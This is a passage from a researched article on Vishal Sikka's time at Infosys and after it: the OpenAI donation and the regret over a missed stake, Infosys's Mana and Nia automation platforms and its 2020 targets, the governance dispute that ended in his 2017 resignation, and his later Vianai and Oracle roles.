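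The $45 billion figure in Goel's post is much harder to defend. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, so she was in effect assuming that Infosys would have got 9% of it for $1 billion. Microsoft did invest $1 billion in July 2019, but it put in many billions more before its stake reached 27%. Nobody knows what terms Infosys would have got. It had a different chief executive by 2019 and is not known to have asked for any.

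Infosys has no claim on the Foundation's shares, and neither does any other donor, including Musk, who gave thirteen times as much. Infosys's $3 million was about 2.25% of what the nonprofit received through 2021, and 2.25% of the Foundation's $130 billion stake is $2.9 billion, but this calculation fails for the same reason as the earlier ones. The Foundation controls the company by appointing its board, and must use any money it makes from its stake for charitable purposes. In 2025 it launched a $50 million programme of grants to other nonprofits, equal to more than a third of what all its donors had given it by 2021.

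The regret is more reasonable if it is about 2019, some time after the argument between Sikka and Murthy had ended. Infosys had an early connection with OpenAI through Sikka, and if it had stayed close, it might have heard about that year's investment round and joined it, as Hoffman's foundation did. Even so, a sensible board might have declined to buy into an unprofitable laboratory that was controlled by a charity and had not yet sold a product.

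### Partners in 2026

Infosys and OpenAI became business partners in April 2026, more than ten years after the donation. OpenAI lists Infosys in its partner directory as an "Advanced Partner" and gave it a 2026 award for "Software Modernization at Scale". Modernisation means updating or rewriting the old programs that large companies still depend on, which is close to the maintenance work Infosys has sold since its early years. Infosys says in the directory that it serves clients in 59 countries, and it sells its AI services under the name Topaz.

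This is a commercial arrangement, not an equity stake, so Infosys gains from it only by selling more work to its own clients. Many other service companies can do the same. Sikka had begun trying to automate this kind of maintenance work inside Infosys a decade earlier.

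## Infosys's own AI programme under Sikka, 2014 to 2017

Sikka wanted Infosys to sell software along with its engineers' time, so that revenue could grow faster than the workforce. In April 2015 he set goals for 2020 of $20 billion in yearly revenue, a 30% operating margin and $80,000 of revenue per employee. The Hindu reported that Infosys had just finished a year with $8.7 billion in revenue and a 26% margin.

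### The 2020 target

Sikka arrived at his $20 billion revenue target by multiplying 250,000 employees by $80,000 each, according to Deccan Herald. Infosys then had 176,000 employees, who brought in about $52,300 each. At that rate it would have needed 382,000 people to reach the target, but Sikka expected to add only about 70,000. Software and better-paid work had to make up the difference. In his letter to shareholders that year, he set a goal of raising productivity in the existing services by at least 30%. Even if clients had let Infosys keep the whole gain, a 30% increase would have lifted revenue per employee to only $68,000, short of the $80,000 he had assumed.

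Sikka broke down the $20 billion total at an investor conference in May 2015 (Infosys transcript, *Cowen & Co. TMT Conference*, 2015). Existing services, "renewed" with automation, would bring in $16.5 billion, new platforms and applications $2 billion, and acquisitions $1.5 billion. The existing services would have to grow by about 13% a year. He called the $20 billion "eminently doable".

As an example of the new model, he described upgrading a client's SAP system. Infosys would normally have offered a team for a certain time at a certain price. With software from Panaya, a company it had just bought, it could send a smaller team and earn a software company's margin on part of the job.

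Sikka explained his reasoning more fully in a talk on 13 February 2017, published in Infosys' *Investor Conference* (2017). He said that if three people can do a job that used to take ten, whoever made the software that replaced the other seven captures the value of their work, so Infosys needed its own software. He also wanted to sell it to clients, because he thought a tool used only within Infosys would never have to be as good as competing tools.

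### Mana and Nia

Infosys engineers had already tried something similar at Boeing. They built a system that recorded how Boeing's engineers designed parts, so that the company could reuse the knowledge on later models. Sikka said in 2015 that the system had adapted many floor beams from the 747-400 to the 747-800 entirely automatically, and more complex ones with about 60% automation. He wanted to do the same with the old computer systems of banks and manufacturers, where much of the knowledge of how the systems work is in the heads of the people who maintain them.

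The result was Mana, which Infosys launched on 28 April 2016 (Infosys, 2016). It had three parts, all based on open-source software. The Infosys Information Platform analysed a client's data. The Infosys Automation Platform learned from maintenance work how staff diagnosed faults, who dealt with them, and what fixed them. The Infosys Knowledge Platform stored what people knew about a system as an ontology, a formal map of things and the relations between them, so that the knowledge would survive when the system changed. The ontology is closer to the logical AI Sikka studied at Stanford than to the neural networks OpenAI was working on.

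Suppose a retailer's price update fails every few weeks. Someone logs a ticket, someone else forwards it to the right team, and an engineer finds that a file arrived late and restarts the job. After enough of these tickets, a system like Mana could send the next one straight to the right team and suggest the late file as the cause. Eventually it could restart the job itself.

Infosys said a food and drink manufacturer was using Mana to resolve recurring tickets in its sales planning. It also said Mana had raised the productivity of one company's field engineers by up to 50% and cut the effort of entering orders at a telecommunications firm by up to 80%. Infosys did not name these clients, and "up to" gives only the best result, so the figures are little guide to what a typical client gained. SiliconANGLE reported in *Outsourcing giant Infosys joins the AI fray* (2016) that Infosys had invested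 hundreds of millions of dollars in its software portfolio under Sikka.

Infosys also used the automation in its own work for clients. By the spring of 2017, according to its annual report (Infosys, 2017), it had automated parts of first- and second-level support, which handle routine problems, and was extending this to the third level, which handles the hardest ones. The company called this moving from a "people-only" model to "people + software".

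Nia replaced Mana on 26 April 2017. In *Purposeful AI™ Shifts Focus to Solving Complex Business Problems* (2017), Infosys described it as Mana combined with machine-learning software from the startup Skytree, tools for reading text, and AssistEdge, its product for automating repetitive office tasks. Infosys now wanted clients to use its AI not only for maintenance but also for business questions, such as forecasting revenue, detecting fraud and working out what was in their contracts. In *Infosys Launches Nia, Its Next-Gen AI Platform*, Constellation Research welcomed the merger of so many separate parts, but one of its analysts warned that Infosys had to settle on a name if it wanted to build an AI brand.

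### Whether the products used OpenAI's research

There is no good evidence that Infosys's two AI platforms used OpenAI's work. Infosys listed the main parts of each platform at launch and did not mention OpenAI either time. In his February 2017 talk, Sikka said he was "very proud" that Infosys was one of OpenAI's sponsors, and praised its 45 researchers and Universe, a software package it had recently released. But he said this while surveying progress elsewhere, including Google's Go-playing program AlphaGo and a program that had beaten professional poker players. He discussed Mana at length in the same speech without connecting it to OpenAI.

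Infosys gained more machine-learning expertise through a deal with Skytree. Sikka told reporters that the deal had brought in eight people with doctorates, according to Constellation Research. OpenAI had no commercial product to offer Infosys while Sikka was there.

AIM has claimed that an initiative to integrate OpenAI's technology into Infosys ended abruptly when Sikka left. The article gives no source, and its summary is wrong about the size of the donation. Infosys engineers may have used some of OpenAI's published code, since they built on open-source software and OpenAI gave much of its work away.

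### Retraining the staff

Sikka trained far more employees in design thinking than in AI. Design thinking means finding out what problem a product's users have before building a solution. Sikka hoped it would teach engineers who were used to following instructions to suggest ideas themselves. By July 2017 Infosys had trained more than 142,000 people in it, about 70% of the workforce, and just over 2,100 in Nia, according to Infosys' *Earnings Call-1* (2017). Sikka was surprised by how easily the design training spread, and credited Murthy, who had built up the company's capacity to train large numbers of employees.

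Sikka launched a programme called Zero Distance in March 2015, after reading the survey in which clients gave Infosys low marks for innovation. Every project team had to propose an improvement the client had not asked for. Within two years nearly all projects had a plan, though he admitted that most of the ideas were small. By July 2017 the teams had produced more than 16,500 ideas and put about 2,200 of them, or 13%, into practice with clients. One was an app that helped an Australian retailer's staff collect the goods for customers' orders.

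A second programme, Zero Bench, gave short internal jobs to employees who were waiting for a client project. Sikka thought the experience made new recruits easier to place and credited it with part of the rise in utilisation. Excluding trainees, utilisation reached 84% in the spring of 2017, the highest in 15 years. This gain came more from better use of staff time than from AI.

### What the software earned and saved

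New software brought in 1.6% of Infosys's revenue in the three months to June 2017, or a little over $40 million. This included Nia, Panaya, the online shopping software Skava and a group of business applications called Edge. At that rate, they would have brought in about $170 million a year, while Sikka wanted $2 billion by 2020 from a somewhat broader group of new businesses. Infosys did not publish a separate figure for Nia, its AI platform, but Nia must have earned less than 1.6% of revenue.

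New services such as cyber security and cloud computing brought in more, at 8.3% of revenue. Sikka said that the new services and software together accounted for about half of the $2 billion in yearly revenue that Infosys had added since April 2015.

The number of clients using the AI is unclear. In April 2017 Sikka told analysts that Mana had more than 50 customers and 150 engagements (Infosys, *Earnings Call-2*, 2017). Two weeks later Infosys gave the same numbers for Mana and AssistEdge combined. Sikka also said that Mana had "more than doubled every quarter" since its launch, without saying what had doubled. It can't have been the number of engagements, because clients had signed only 27 of the 150 in the latest quarter. By July he put the number of Nia clients at 70.

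Automation probably mattered more inside Infosys than as a product. The company measured the savings in full-time equivalents, each a year's work by one full-time employee. Ravi Kumar, its deputy chief operating officer, estimated that automation had saved 11,000 of these in the year to March 2017, about 5.5% of the workforce, and Infosys reported another 3,500 for the following quarter. Most of the savings in early 2017 came from application maintenance, back-office work and infrastructure management. Sikka had said AI would transform much the same services in his December 2015 post about OpenAI, NDTV reported.

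The 11,000 is an internal estimate of effort, not a count of jobs lost. Sikka said that only some of the savings came from Mana, so the figure doesn't measure Mana's success either. In July 2017 M. D. Ranganath, the chief financial officer, told analysts that the workforce had grown by 0.8% in a year while revenue grew by 6%. He asked whether this was due to utilisation alone or also to automation, and said, "We do not want to jump to conclusions."

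Anantha Radhakrishnan, who ran the back-office business, said in October 2017 that Infosys also promised its clients some of the productivity gains by contract, then tried to exceed that amount and keep the extra. Across the company, Infosys was getting more done per employee. The volume of work rose by 10.2% in the year to March 2017, while prices fell by 1.9% after adjusting for exchange rates.

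### AI and jobs

In public, Sikka first presented AI as help for workers. When Infosys launched Mana in April 2016, he said that "purposeful AI is about leveraging technology to amplify people", and that automating repetitive tasks would free them to think about bigger opportunities. He made a similar argument that year in his annual report letter to shareholders, where he also mentioned OpenAI.

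On 13 February 2017, Sikka told investors that anyone who walked around an Indian IT company's offices would see that "a huge number of these jobs are going to go away". He said it might take two years or ten, but he had no doubt that automation would replace them. He was also disappointed by how slowly the industry, which employed about 3.7 million people, had taken up automation.

These statements are compatible if workers move to new jobs as fast as automation removes the old ones, which is what Sikka proposed. Infosys would automate work that had become a commodity and retrain its people for work that was still scarce. He said engineers who could build self-driving cars were worth millions of dollars each, and asked what would happen if Infosys could produce a hundred thousand of them. He expected AI to solve any well-specified problem within his listeners' lifetimes, leaving people to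 find the problems.

The weak point is demand, because a hundred thousand self-driving-car engineers would not be worth millions each, and clients would have to want as much of the new work as they had bought of the old. Infosys took on about 5,500 people in the first nine months of the 2017 financial year, down from 17,500 in the same months a year earlier. Sikka cited this drop in the same talk as proof of rising productivity. In the spring of 2017 the workforce shrank by 1,811. Infosys could manage this without mass dismissals because about 15% of its staff left every year, so some of the people who lost out to automation were probably graduates it never hired.

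### The end of the target

Infosys's revenue passed $10 billion in the year to March 2017, but its margin and revenue per employee were further from Sikka's goals than when he set them.

| | Year to March 2015 | Year to March 2017 | Goal for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.7 billion | $10.2 billion | $20 billion |
| Operating margin | 26% | 24.7% | 30% |
| Revenue per employee | about $52,300 | $51,375 | $80,000 |

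Revenue would have had to grow by nearly 20% a year from then on to reach $20 billion by the end of 2020. Infosys was forecasting growth of 6.5% to 8.5% for the next year.

Infosys was slow to back away from its $20 billion revenue target. In July 2016, after the company missed its revenue estimates, Sikka told Business Standard that one quarter or even one year should not affect a long-term ambition. That October Shinde Nadhe, in *Why Sikka's $20-bn dream seems just an aspirational target?*, noted that Infosys had cut its forecast for the year twice. The chairman, R. Seshasayee, had recently insisted that the $20 billion was a target and not an aspiration, but four months later Sikka said it had "always been an aspiration".

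Firstpost, in *Infosys misses revenue target, but aims to hit $20 bn topline*, reported that the company was still repeating the goal in April 2017. Seshasayee backed away from it at the annual meeting on 24 June, calling the 2020 goals "daunting". Reuters reported in *India's Infosys says reassessing long-term goals due to tougher market* (2017) that the company was reassessing its long-term targets. In 2019, with a quarter to go before 2020, Deccan Herald wrote that Infosys had no chance of reaching the goal.

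Some of the reasons lay outside the company. Western clients were signing fewer new deals across the Indian industry, and the United States was considering visa changes that would raise costs, as Reuters (2017) reported. Ranganath showed shareholders that Infosys, which had lagged behind the industry's growth when Sikka arrived, had roughly matched it for two years, according to Infosys' *36th Annual General Meeting* (2017). Group-wide staff turnover had fallen from 23.4% to just under 15% by early 2017, and client satisfaction was the highest in the survey's 12 years.

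At the India Today summit in February 2026, someone asked Sikka why Infosys had not fully become the AI-first company he had described. "We built our own platform back then," he said, according to Business Today, and "with what we had, we did what we could". This is a fair defence of the software, because although Mana could learn from maintenance records, no company in 2016 had a system that could write and repair large programs by itself. His answer is less convincing as a defence of the target, because he had set it with the same technology in mind.

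Sikka's successors kept most of the programme. Nandan Nilekani, the Infosys co-founder who became chairman after Sikka resigned, said on 24 October 2017 that the company would redouble its investment in Nia, which he described as a set of open-source components joined by connectors. In Infosys' *Press Call* (2017), reporters suggested that his new strategy was the same as Sikka's, and he replied, "Strategy is not power point." He would not say that the previous management had executed badly, but stressed that his own plan came out of talks with hundreds of employees and that everyone had now accepted it.

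## Sikka's resignation from Infosys in August 2017

Sikka resigned on 18 August 2017 after an argument about a payment to a former finance chief. Murthy and other founders had been asking the board about the payment for more than a year, and anonymous letter writers had linked it to a company Infosys bought in early 2015. The argument had little to do with Sikka's automation, which was saving Infosys labour by that summer, or with the revenue he had hoped for by 2020, which was out of reach.

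### Panaya and its price

The company was Panaya, the Israeli software firm whose tools Sikka had used to explain his new business model. Infosys paid $200 million for it. A new investor had bought into Panaya on 8 January 2015, shortly before the deal. An anonymous complainant later claimed that Infosys had paid 25% more than that investor's valuation, which would put the valuation at about $160 million. Panaya's shareholders included Hasso Plattner, a co-founder of SAP, where Sikka had worked for twelve years.

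Infosys (2017) rejected the complaint on 20 February 2017 and called it libellous. The company replied that the January investor had bought less than 15% of Panaya, while Infosys had bought all of it, and that buyers pay extra for control. They usually do, so a 25% premium is not suspicious in itself, but it doesn't show that Panaya was worth the price. Deutsche Bank had valued Panaya, and the directors, who knew about Plattner's shares, had unanimously approved a price within the bank's range.

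The complainant also alleged that Panaya's shareholders had taken out the $20 million the company received just before the sale. This was easier to check because Infosys had already published Panaya's cash balance at the takeover, $18.6 million. According to Infosys, the complainant had looked at the accounts of only one of Panaya's four legal entities.

### Rajiv Bansal's severance

Rajiv Bansal, the chief financial officer, left Infosys on 11 October 2015. He and Sikka had allegedly fallen out over Panaya, according to Rediff's *A two-year saga nearing closure at Infosys* (2019). The company agreed to pay him 173.8 million rupees in severance, about $2.7 million at the time, but suspended payments from April 2016 after paying roughly 50 million rupees.

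Bansal, the finance chief, may have objected to an acquisition, so a large payment to him was bound to look like a way to keep him quiet. It was usually called "hush money", and Rediff's *Murthy reveals his 3 key concerns about Infosys* (2017) lists it among Murthy's complaints. Sikka denied the accusation. At a press conference on 13 February 2017, he said he had already explained the matter 30 or 40 times. According to Infosys' *Transcript* (2017), he said there had been "team chemistry issues" among the managers, he and Bansal had agreed to part, and "there was nothing else".

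R. Seshasayee, the chairman, added that Bansal had certified the accounts that included Panaya. That is weak evidence about whether there was a quarrel, since a finance chief can certify that the accounts record a purchase correctly and still think the price was too high.

Murthy complained mainly that he could not get a straight answer. In a speech to investors on 29 August 2017, reprinted by the Indian news site The News Minute as *Whatever I have stood for is in the interest of Infosys*, he recounted the replies he remembered. At the annual meeting on 18 June 2016, Seshasayee told shareholders that the board had agreed to the sum because finance chiefs know a lot of price-sensitive information. Ten days later, Seshasayee told Murthy, Nilekani and the other founders that David Kennedy, the general counsel, had made the decision.

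Murthy said that on 15 July the director Jeffrey Lehman called the reason confidential, and that another director, Roopa Kudva, said the founders would have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to hear it. In October Seshasayee said the board had felt generous.

This is one side's recollection of private meetings. The four explanations could all be true, if Kennedy proposed the payment and the board approved it partly from generosity and partly to protect information. But no earlier finance chief had received such terms, and a shareholder who heard four explanations in four months had good reason to keep asking.

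Seshasayee conceded some of this in February 2017. He said the board had used its own judgement to set the sum and in hindsight might have judged differently. Infosys had since hired a consultant to compare severance terms and had written fixed terms into its senior managers' contracts. Kennedy had also left with a payoff of a year's pay, which his contract already guaranteed him.

### Sikka's pay and expenses

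The founders' other complaints concerned Sikka more directly, including his pay. In 2016 the board raised his potential pay to $11 million a year. Seshasayee said that the cash part fell from $5.08 million to $4 million, that $2 million depended on Sikka staying, and that about $5 million depended on meeting very high targets. Shareholders approved the package with more than 98% of the votes cast, though Seshasayee accepted that some found it excessive by Infosys's past standards.

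Critics also attacked his travel and his office. Seshasayee checked three months of flights and found that Sikka covered 50,000 to 60,000 kilometres a month, 8% of it in chartered planes, or roughly the distance of one flight across the United States each month. Infosys had also rented a building on a high street in Palo Alto, because Sikka did not want clients to think of the company as a back office. The press had reported a cost of 1 million a month, presumably in dollars. Seshasayee answered that Infosys had sublet a substantial part of the space and that rents were higher in the Bay Area than in India.

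None of this was improper, but the founders had built Infosys on frugality. When a reporter asked Seshasayee whether the two sides now had different values, he described it instead as a difference of culture, like the one between him and his son.

They also disagreed about who should sit on the board. People had questioned Punita Kumar Sinha's appointment because of her husband's profession, but Seshasayee thought a woman should not be judged that way. The founders had proposed D. N. Prahlad, and the board appointed him after four directors interviewed him.

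### What the investigators found

When an anonymous complaint about Bansal's severance first reached the company, the board wrote back to the sender's address and offered to pay for a law firm of the sender's choice to receive any evidence. The sender did not reply, even after a reminder. Infosys then had an Indian law firm, Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, investigate. The firm concluded that nobody had meant to buy Bansal's silence, and Infosys posted the result on its website in October 2016.

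Two more complaints, dated 12 and 19 February 2017, went to the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, which forwarded them to Infosys. In March the board's audit committee hired Gibson Dunn, an American law firm, and Control Risks, a consultancy that investigates fraud. According to Infosys (2017), neither firm did other work for the company.

The investigators were to examine whether anyone had acted improperly in buying Panaya and another company, Skava, and whether the acquisitions team had skipped approvals. They were also to examine whether Sikka had asked for improper deals with customers and whether his pay and expenses were excessive, and to review the two earlier inquiries into Bansal's departure. They interviewed more than 50 people and searched many thousands of emails.

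The two lawyers in charge, both former senior US prosecutors, reported in June that they had found "no evidence whatsoever" for any of the new allegations (Stevens and Wagner, 2017, *Audit Committee’s Investigation of 2017 Whistleblower Allegations*). They found no kickbacks or conflicts of interest in the acquisitions, and no excessive variable pay or unreasonable expenses. They judged the two earlier inquiries thorough and their conclusions reasonable.

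Infosys published this two-page summary on 23 June and kept the full report private. Murthy wanted all of it. He accepted that Stevens and Wagner had cleared the managers of profiting from the acquisitions, but he said they had not addressed how the board had handled the severance. The February complainant had alleged that no committee had approved Bansal's agreement, that Infosys had not announced it when it should have, and that the company had paid him before finishing an inquiry into claims he had made.

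Murthy was right about the summary. Stevens and Wagner wrote only one sentence about the severance, which concerned the quality of the earlier inquiries, and did not say whether any committee had voted on it. The audit committee, which Kudva chaired, had hired the investigators, so they were working for one of the bodies whose conduct was in question.

The board argued that employees would not speak openly in future if Infosys published what they had told investigators. That is a good reason to withhold interviews, but the board could have said in one sentence whether a committee had approved a payment, without identifying any witness.

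### 18 August 2017

Sikka's resignation letter, which BloombergQuint's *Vishal Sikka’s Resignation Letter To Infosys Board* (2017) reproduces in full, begins with the death of an employee who had been working on Nia. Sikka then wrote about a program from "OpenAI (yes, that OpenAI)" that had just beaten leading players of the video game Dota 2, and about the violence in Charlottesville, Virginia, that month. He then said he had joined Infosys to transform it and was resigning because what he called a "continuous drumbeat of distractions and negativity" was stopping him.

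Sikka complained of false and increasingly personal attacks, which he said several independent investigations had disproved. He said he had recently spent hundreds of hours dealing with them and that, worse, "the very people from whom we all expected the most steadfast support" had amplified them. He did not name Murthy.

In a statement issued the same day, the board called Murthy's "continuous assault" the primary reason for the resignation. A letter by Murthy had just reached the press, and the board took it as an attack on its integrity. The directors accused him of demanding policy and management changes and board seats for people he chose, and of threatening to attack them in the media if they refused. They said he had wanted them to comply without revealing that the demands were his. DeshGujarat's *Official press statements by Infosys on Vishal Sikka’s resignation* (2017) has the full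 text.

The board also said that Gibson Dunn had interviewed Murthy and invited him to supply evidence about Panaya, and that he had supplied none. That counts against him on Panaya, but the board published no letters or minutes to support its account of the threats. It had welcomed at least one of the founders' candidates, Prahlad, and in February Seshasayee had called the founders passionate people whose messages the board had a duty to hear.

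Murthy replied within hours that the statement had "deeply anguished" him and that it was beneath his dignity to answer its insinuations, according to The Quint's *Infosys Board, Narayana Murthy Engage in War of Words Over Sikka* (2017). Udayavani's *‘Vishal’ shake up at Infosys; Sikka logs out as CEO* (2017) reported that he later added that all he had wanted as a shareholder was good governance. But he had recently claimed that some directors thought Sikka better suited to be a chief technology officer than a chief executive, according to DW's *Vishal Sikka resigns as Infosys CEO after rift with founders*. That is hard to reconcile with a concern only for governance, because it publicly repeated a damaging opinion about Sikka's ability.

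Infosys's shares in New York fell by $1.44, or 9%, to $14.49, the technology trade publication CRN reported in *Infosys CEO Pens Shocking Resignation Letter*. By late October the company had lost about 217 billion rupees ($3.3 billion) of market value in two months, according to *Is turning a blind eye to Murthy the only way ahead* in the Indian news magazine The Week. The loss was more than a thousand times the severance that began the quarrel, though other factors also affect share prices.

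The two sides also disagreed about Sikka's results. The board pointed out that quarterly revenue had risen from $2.13 billion to $2.65 billion under him and that Infosys, once behind its industry, was now in the top quartile. Murthy told investors that in his own last 15 months he had doubled yearly growth to 11.6%, a rate Infosys had "not achieved since". The company's accounts support him, showing dollar revenue growth of 5.6%, 9.1% and 7.4% in the three years after Murthy left. But the whole industry had slowed by then, and Infosys had caught up with it.

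### Nilekani's return

The board had planned to keep Sikka as executive vice chairman, on a salary of $1 a year, until it found a new chief executive. Pravin Rao, the chief operating officer, became interim chief executive. The plan lasted six days. Rediff reported that the founders, who held 12.75% of the shares, and about a dozen institutions, which held roughly another 10%, pressed the board to bring back Nilekani. He became chairman on 24 August.

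Seshasayee, Sikka, Lehman and John Etchemendy, the Stanford philosopher who had once taught Sikka, left the board that day (Infosys, 2017). Ravi Venkatesan stepped down as co-chairman but remained a director. Lehman and Etchemendy both cited Sikka's departure as a reason for leaving.

Sikka received $246,575 in place of 90 days' notice, $205,572 in variable pay and 90 days of health cover, and lost the shares he had not yet earned. The cash was about a sixth of the severance the company had agreed to pay Bansal. Sikka's separation agreement barred each side from disparaging the other.

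On 25 August the reshaped board said it had not intended to cause Murthy "any personal distress or anguish" and that the new chairman would get a full briefing on the investigations (Infosys' *Outcome of Board Meeting* (2017)). Four days later, Murthy told investors he was confident Nilekani would put things right.

On 24 October, Nilekani said he was "fully persuaded, as is the entire Board" that the investigators had been correct, according to Business Standard's *Infosys board gives clean chit to Panaya deal*. The board again refused to publish more of the report, saying that doing so would hamper future investigations.

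Nilekani's opinion carries more weight than the old board's because, by Murthy's account, he was one of the founders who questioned Seshasayee in 2016. But he also had reasons to want the matter closed, since he had to calm the company and find a chief executive, and six of the ten directors who had faced the press in February were still on the board. The board appointed Salil Parekh, an executive at the consulting firm Capgemini, that December.

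Little India's *Narayana Murthy ‘Disappointed’ After Nilekani Finds No Wrong in Panaya Deal* quotes Murthy's complaint that the board had still not answered his questions with the transparency they deserved. He said his main question was how and why the board had approved Bansal's severance.

### The regulator's case

The October review had confirmed that Infosys disclosed the severance on time, according to Business Standard's *Nilekani too finds no wrongdoing in Panaya deal*. But early in December, SEBI sent the company a notice alleging that the severance broke Infosys's remuneration policy, that the audit committee had not approved it beforehand, and that Infosys had failed to disclose it in time, according to IIIT's *Ex-CFO Rajiv Bansal’s severance payout*, a copy of a press report from the following month. SEBI also said that the board's nomination and remuneration committee had never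 approved the payment, according to Business Standard's *Infosys pays Rs 34 lakh to settle case with SEBI*.

These were close to the questions Murthy had wanted the full report to answer. SEBI made its allegations after a first examination, though, and never tested them, because Infosys applied on 5 December 2017 to settle without admitting or denying anything. SEBI accepted in an order dated 15 February 2019, and Infosys paid 3,435,000 rupees, about $48,000 (Infosys' *Settlement order issued by the Securities and Exchange Board of India* (2019)). The settlement covered the severance agreement but not Panaya.

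In 2020 the company paid another 600,000 rupees (about $8,000) to settle alleged company law offences over the same agreement, according to Udayavani's *Infosys pays Rs 6 lakh in fees to settle ex-CFO severance payment* (2020).

Sikka had good reason to call the accusations about Panaya baseless, since an outside law firm and then a chairman from the founders' side rejected them. Murthy had good reason to think that the board had mishandled Bansal's severance and was telling shareholders too little about it. Most of SEBI's points were about committees and disclosure, which are more the board's responsibility than a chief executive's. Murthy made the same point after Sikka had left, when he complained that the directors had redirected his questions about them towards Sikka.

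### Whether AI had anything to do with it

Since OpenAI became famous, some people have blamed the quarrel for the $1 billion stake that Infosys supposedly missed. In February 2026 the news agency ANI wrote that Sikka's push to make Infosys an AI company had "reportedly" met resistance from Murthy. The report, published by Asianet Newsable as *Vishal Sikka clarifies 2015 OpenAI link was a philanthropic one*, then lists Murthy's objections as executive pay, governance and the company's culture, and does not include AI among them.

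Murthy did not include OpenAI in his complaints either. In his speech of 29 August 2017 he asked about the severance, the missing approvals and the unpublished report. He mentioned machine learning once, to claim credit for Infosys's first machine-learning automation project, which he said the company had finished for a European telecommunications company in March 2014, while he was in charge. When Seshasayee answered the critics point by point in February 2017, he covered subjects including chartered flights and directors' spouses but did not mention OpenAI.

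That omission is notable given the size of the gift. Sikka recalled that Infosys gave OpenAI about $3 million, slightly more than the severance it agreed with Bansal. Critics who counted the chief executive's flights could easily have attacked a gift of that size to a Californian laboratory that owed Infosys nothing in return. If anyone complained about it privately, the complaint did not become part of the public dispute.

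Sikka mentioned OpenAI in his resignation letter, but only as proof that automation was unstoppable. He did not write that Infosys's founders opposed his AI work. His successors kept most of that work, which suggests it was not the reason for removing him.

In *The eloquence of ‘no comment’* (2026), Suveen Sinha recalls interviewing Sikka in November 2016, amid reports that Murthy disliked the direction Infosys was taking. Tata Sons had just sacked its chairman, Cyrus Mistry, and Sinha asked Sikka whether he might be next. Sikka said it wasn't a fair question. But he also described a recent meeting in London at which Murthy had summed up Sikka's aim as turning engineers who react to problems into engineers who find them. Sikka thought it was a beautiful way of putting it.

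Some of the disputed spending also served Sikka's strategy. He had bought Panaya to sell software along with labour, and he wanted the Palo Alto office to attract people who would not join a back office. The dispute over that spending was therefore partly about the strategy. The board accused Murthy of demanding "operational and management changes" but did not say what they were, and they could have affected the AI programme. Correspondence from the time might show whether they did, but neither side has published any.

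When Sikka explained in 2026 why Infosys had not become an AI-first company, he did not blame the founders. The agreement he signed in 2017 may have influenced what he said, since it barred him from disparaging Infosys. The company has not said how long that restriction was to last.

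## After Infosys: Vianai Systems, Hang Ten Systems and the Oracle board

Sikka founded Vianai Systems in 2019, about two years after he resigned from Infosys. Vianai sells AI software to large companies. At Infosys he had wanted new software to bring in $2 billion a year by 2020, and at Vianai he could try to sell such software without having to find work for about 200,000 employees.

### Vianai's investors and advisers

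Vianai started with $50 million in seed funding. Knowledge at Wharton's *How a New Startup Aims to Use AI to ‘Amplify Humanity’* describes its aim as using AI to tackle "some of the world's biggest problems". It is not clear who led the seed round. SoftBank Vision Fund 2 led the next round, worth $140 million, according to the Indian news site NewsX. A short company profile on the website YesPress dates that round to 2021.

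NewsX is not a careful source on Sikka's career. It dates his departure from Infosys to 2019, two years late, and repeats the story that Infosys nearly joined a much larger investment in OpenAI. But YesPress reports the same size and lead investor for the second round, so those details are probably right.

The other investors included Jim Davidson, a co-founder of the private equity firm Silver Lake; Henry Kravis and George Roberts, co-founders of the private equity firm KKR; and Jerry Yang, a co-founder of Yahoo, according to Lokmat Times. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who was then co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, joined as an adviser.

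Several of the other advisers already knew Sikka well. Alan Kay had been an OpenAI adviser alongside him, and John Etchemendy, Sikka's former teacher, had sat on the Infosys board. Etchemendy ran the Stanford institute with Li, and Sikka advised it. Indra Nooyi, the former head of PepsiCo, and Sebastian Thrun, who founded Google's research laboratory X, were also advisers. Their names would have helped Vianai get meetings with large companies, but they are little evidence of how well its software worked.

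### How Vianai's finance software is meant to work

Sikka showed an early version of Vianai's platform at Oracle's OpenWorld conference on 17 September 2019. He said Vianai had created its own programming language so that more developers and companies could use machine learning.

Vianai's main product later became Conversational Finance, which runs on a platform called hila. According to SignalBase's *Funding news*, it combines generative AI built for finance with "anti-hallucination techniques". Hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact, are especially dangerous in finance because an invented total looks much like a real one.

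Software of this kind usually takes its figures from a database rather than from the language model. If a manager asks how much more the company spent on travel in the second quarter than in the first, the model translates the question into a database query, an instruction to add up the travel entries for each quarter. The database runs the query and returns, say, $3.0 million and $3.6 million. The model then writes that spending rose by $600,000.

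Before running the query, the software can confirm that every table and column in it exists, since models sometimes invent them. Afterwards, it can compare each number in the answer with the database's results. If the model writes "$6 million" and that doesn't match, the software can try again or refuse to answer.

Neither check catches a query that is valid but wrong. If the model leaves out a foreign subsidiary, or adds up the travel budget instead of the money spent, the database will correctly total the wrong set of figures, and every number in the answer will match its result. Catching this requires knowing what the company means by "travel", so software that already contains definitions for finance has an advantage over a general chatbot. Vianai's techniques presumably include checks like these, and may well include more.

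Sikka's doctoral thesis proposed much the same division of labour, with specialised routines in place of the database. He has also published an argument about why language models make such errors.

Independent evidence of how well the products worked is hard to find. In a Vianai press release about new executives, published by the trade site MarTech Series as *VIANAI Systems Grows Leadership Team to Support its Strong Momentum*, Sikka said business leaders were tiring of the hype around early AI and seeing what Vianai's products could do for them. A founder would say that however well the products worked. A customer could provide stronger evidence by putting a few hundred questions with known answers to Conversational Finance and publishing the number it got wrong. Large companies rarely publish anything about their internal finance systems, however, so the lack of such results is only weak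 evidence against Vianai.

### Sikka's seat on the Oracle board

On 9 December 2019, Oracle (2019) announced that it had named Sikka to its board. Oracle sells databases, business applications and cloud computing, and was SAP's main rival in much of that business. At SAP, Sikka had been best known for HANA, a database that competed with Oracle's. He now called the Oracle Database "the heartbeat and life-blood" of every large organisation in the world.

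Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder and chairman, said Sikka's knowledge of AI made him well suited to give strategic advice "to our company and to our customers". Directors normally oversee a company on behalf of its shareholders, so advising customers would have been an unusual part of the job.

Oracle did not count Sikka as an independent director. Its proxy statement to shareholders for the 2024 annual meeting listed 10 of its 15 directors as independent. Of the other five, three were Oracle executives and two, Sikka and Renée James, were not.

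Under New York Stock Exchange rules, a director is independent only if the board finds that he or she has no material relationship with the company. Large payments between the company and a business the director runs can prevent that finding. James had a clear financial tie to Oracle through Ampere, the chip designer she ran. Oracle owned about 29% of Ampere and invested another $600 million in it that year through debt that it could convert into shares.

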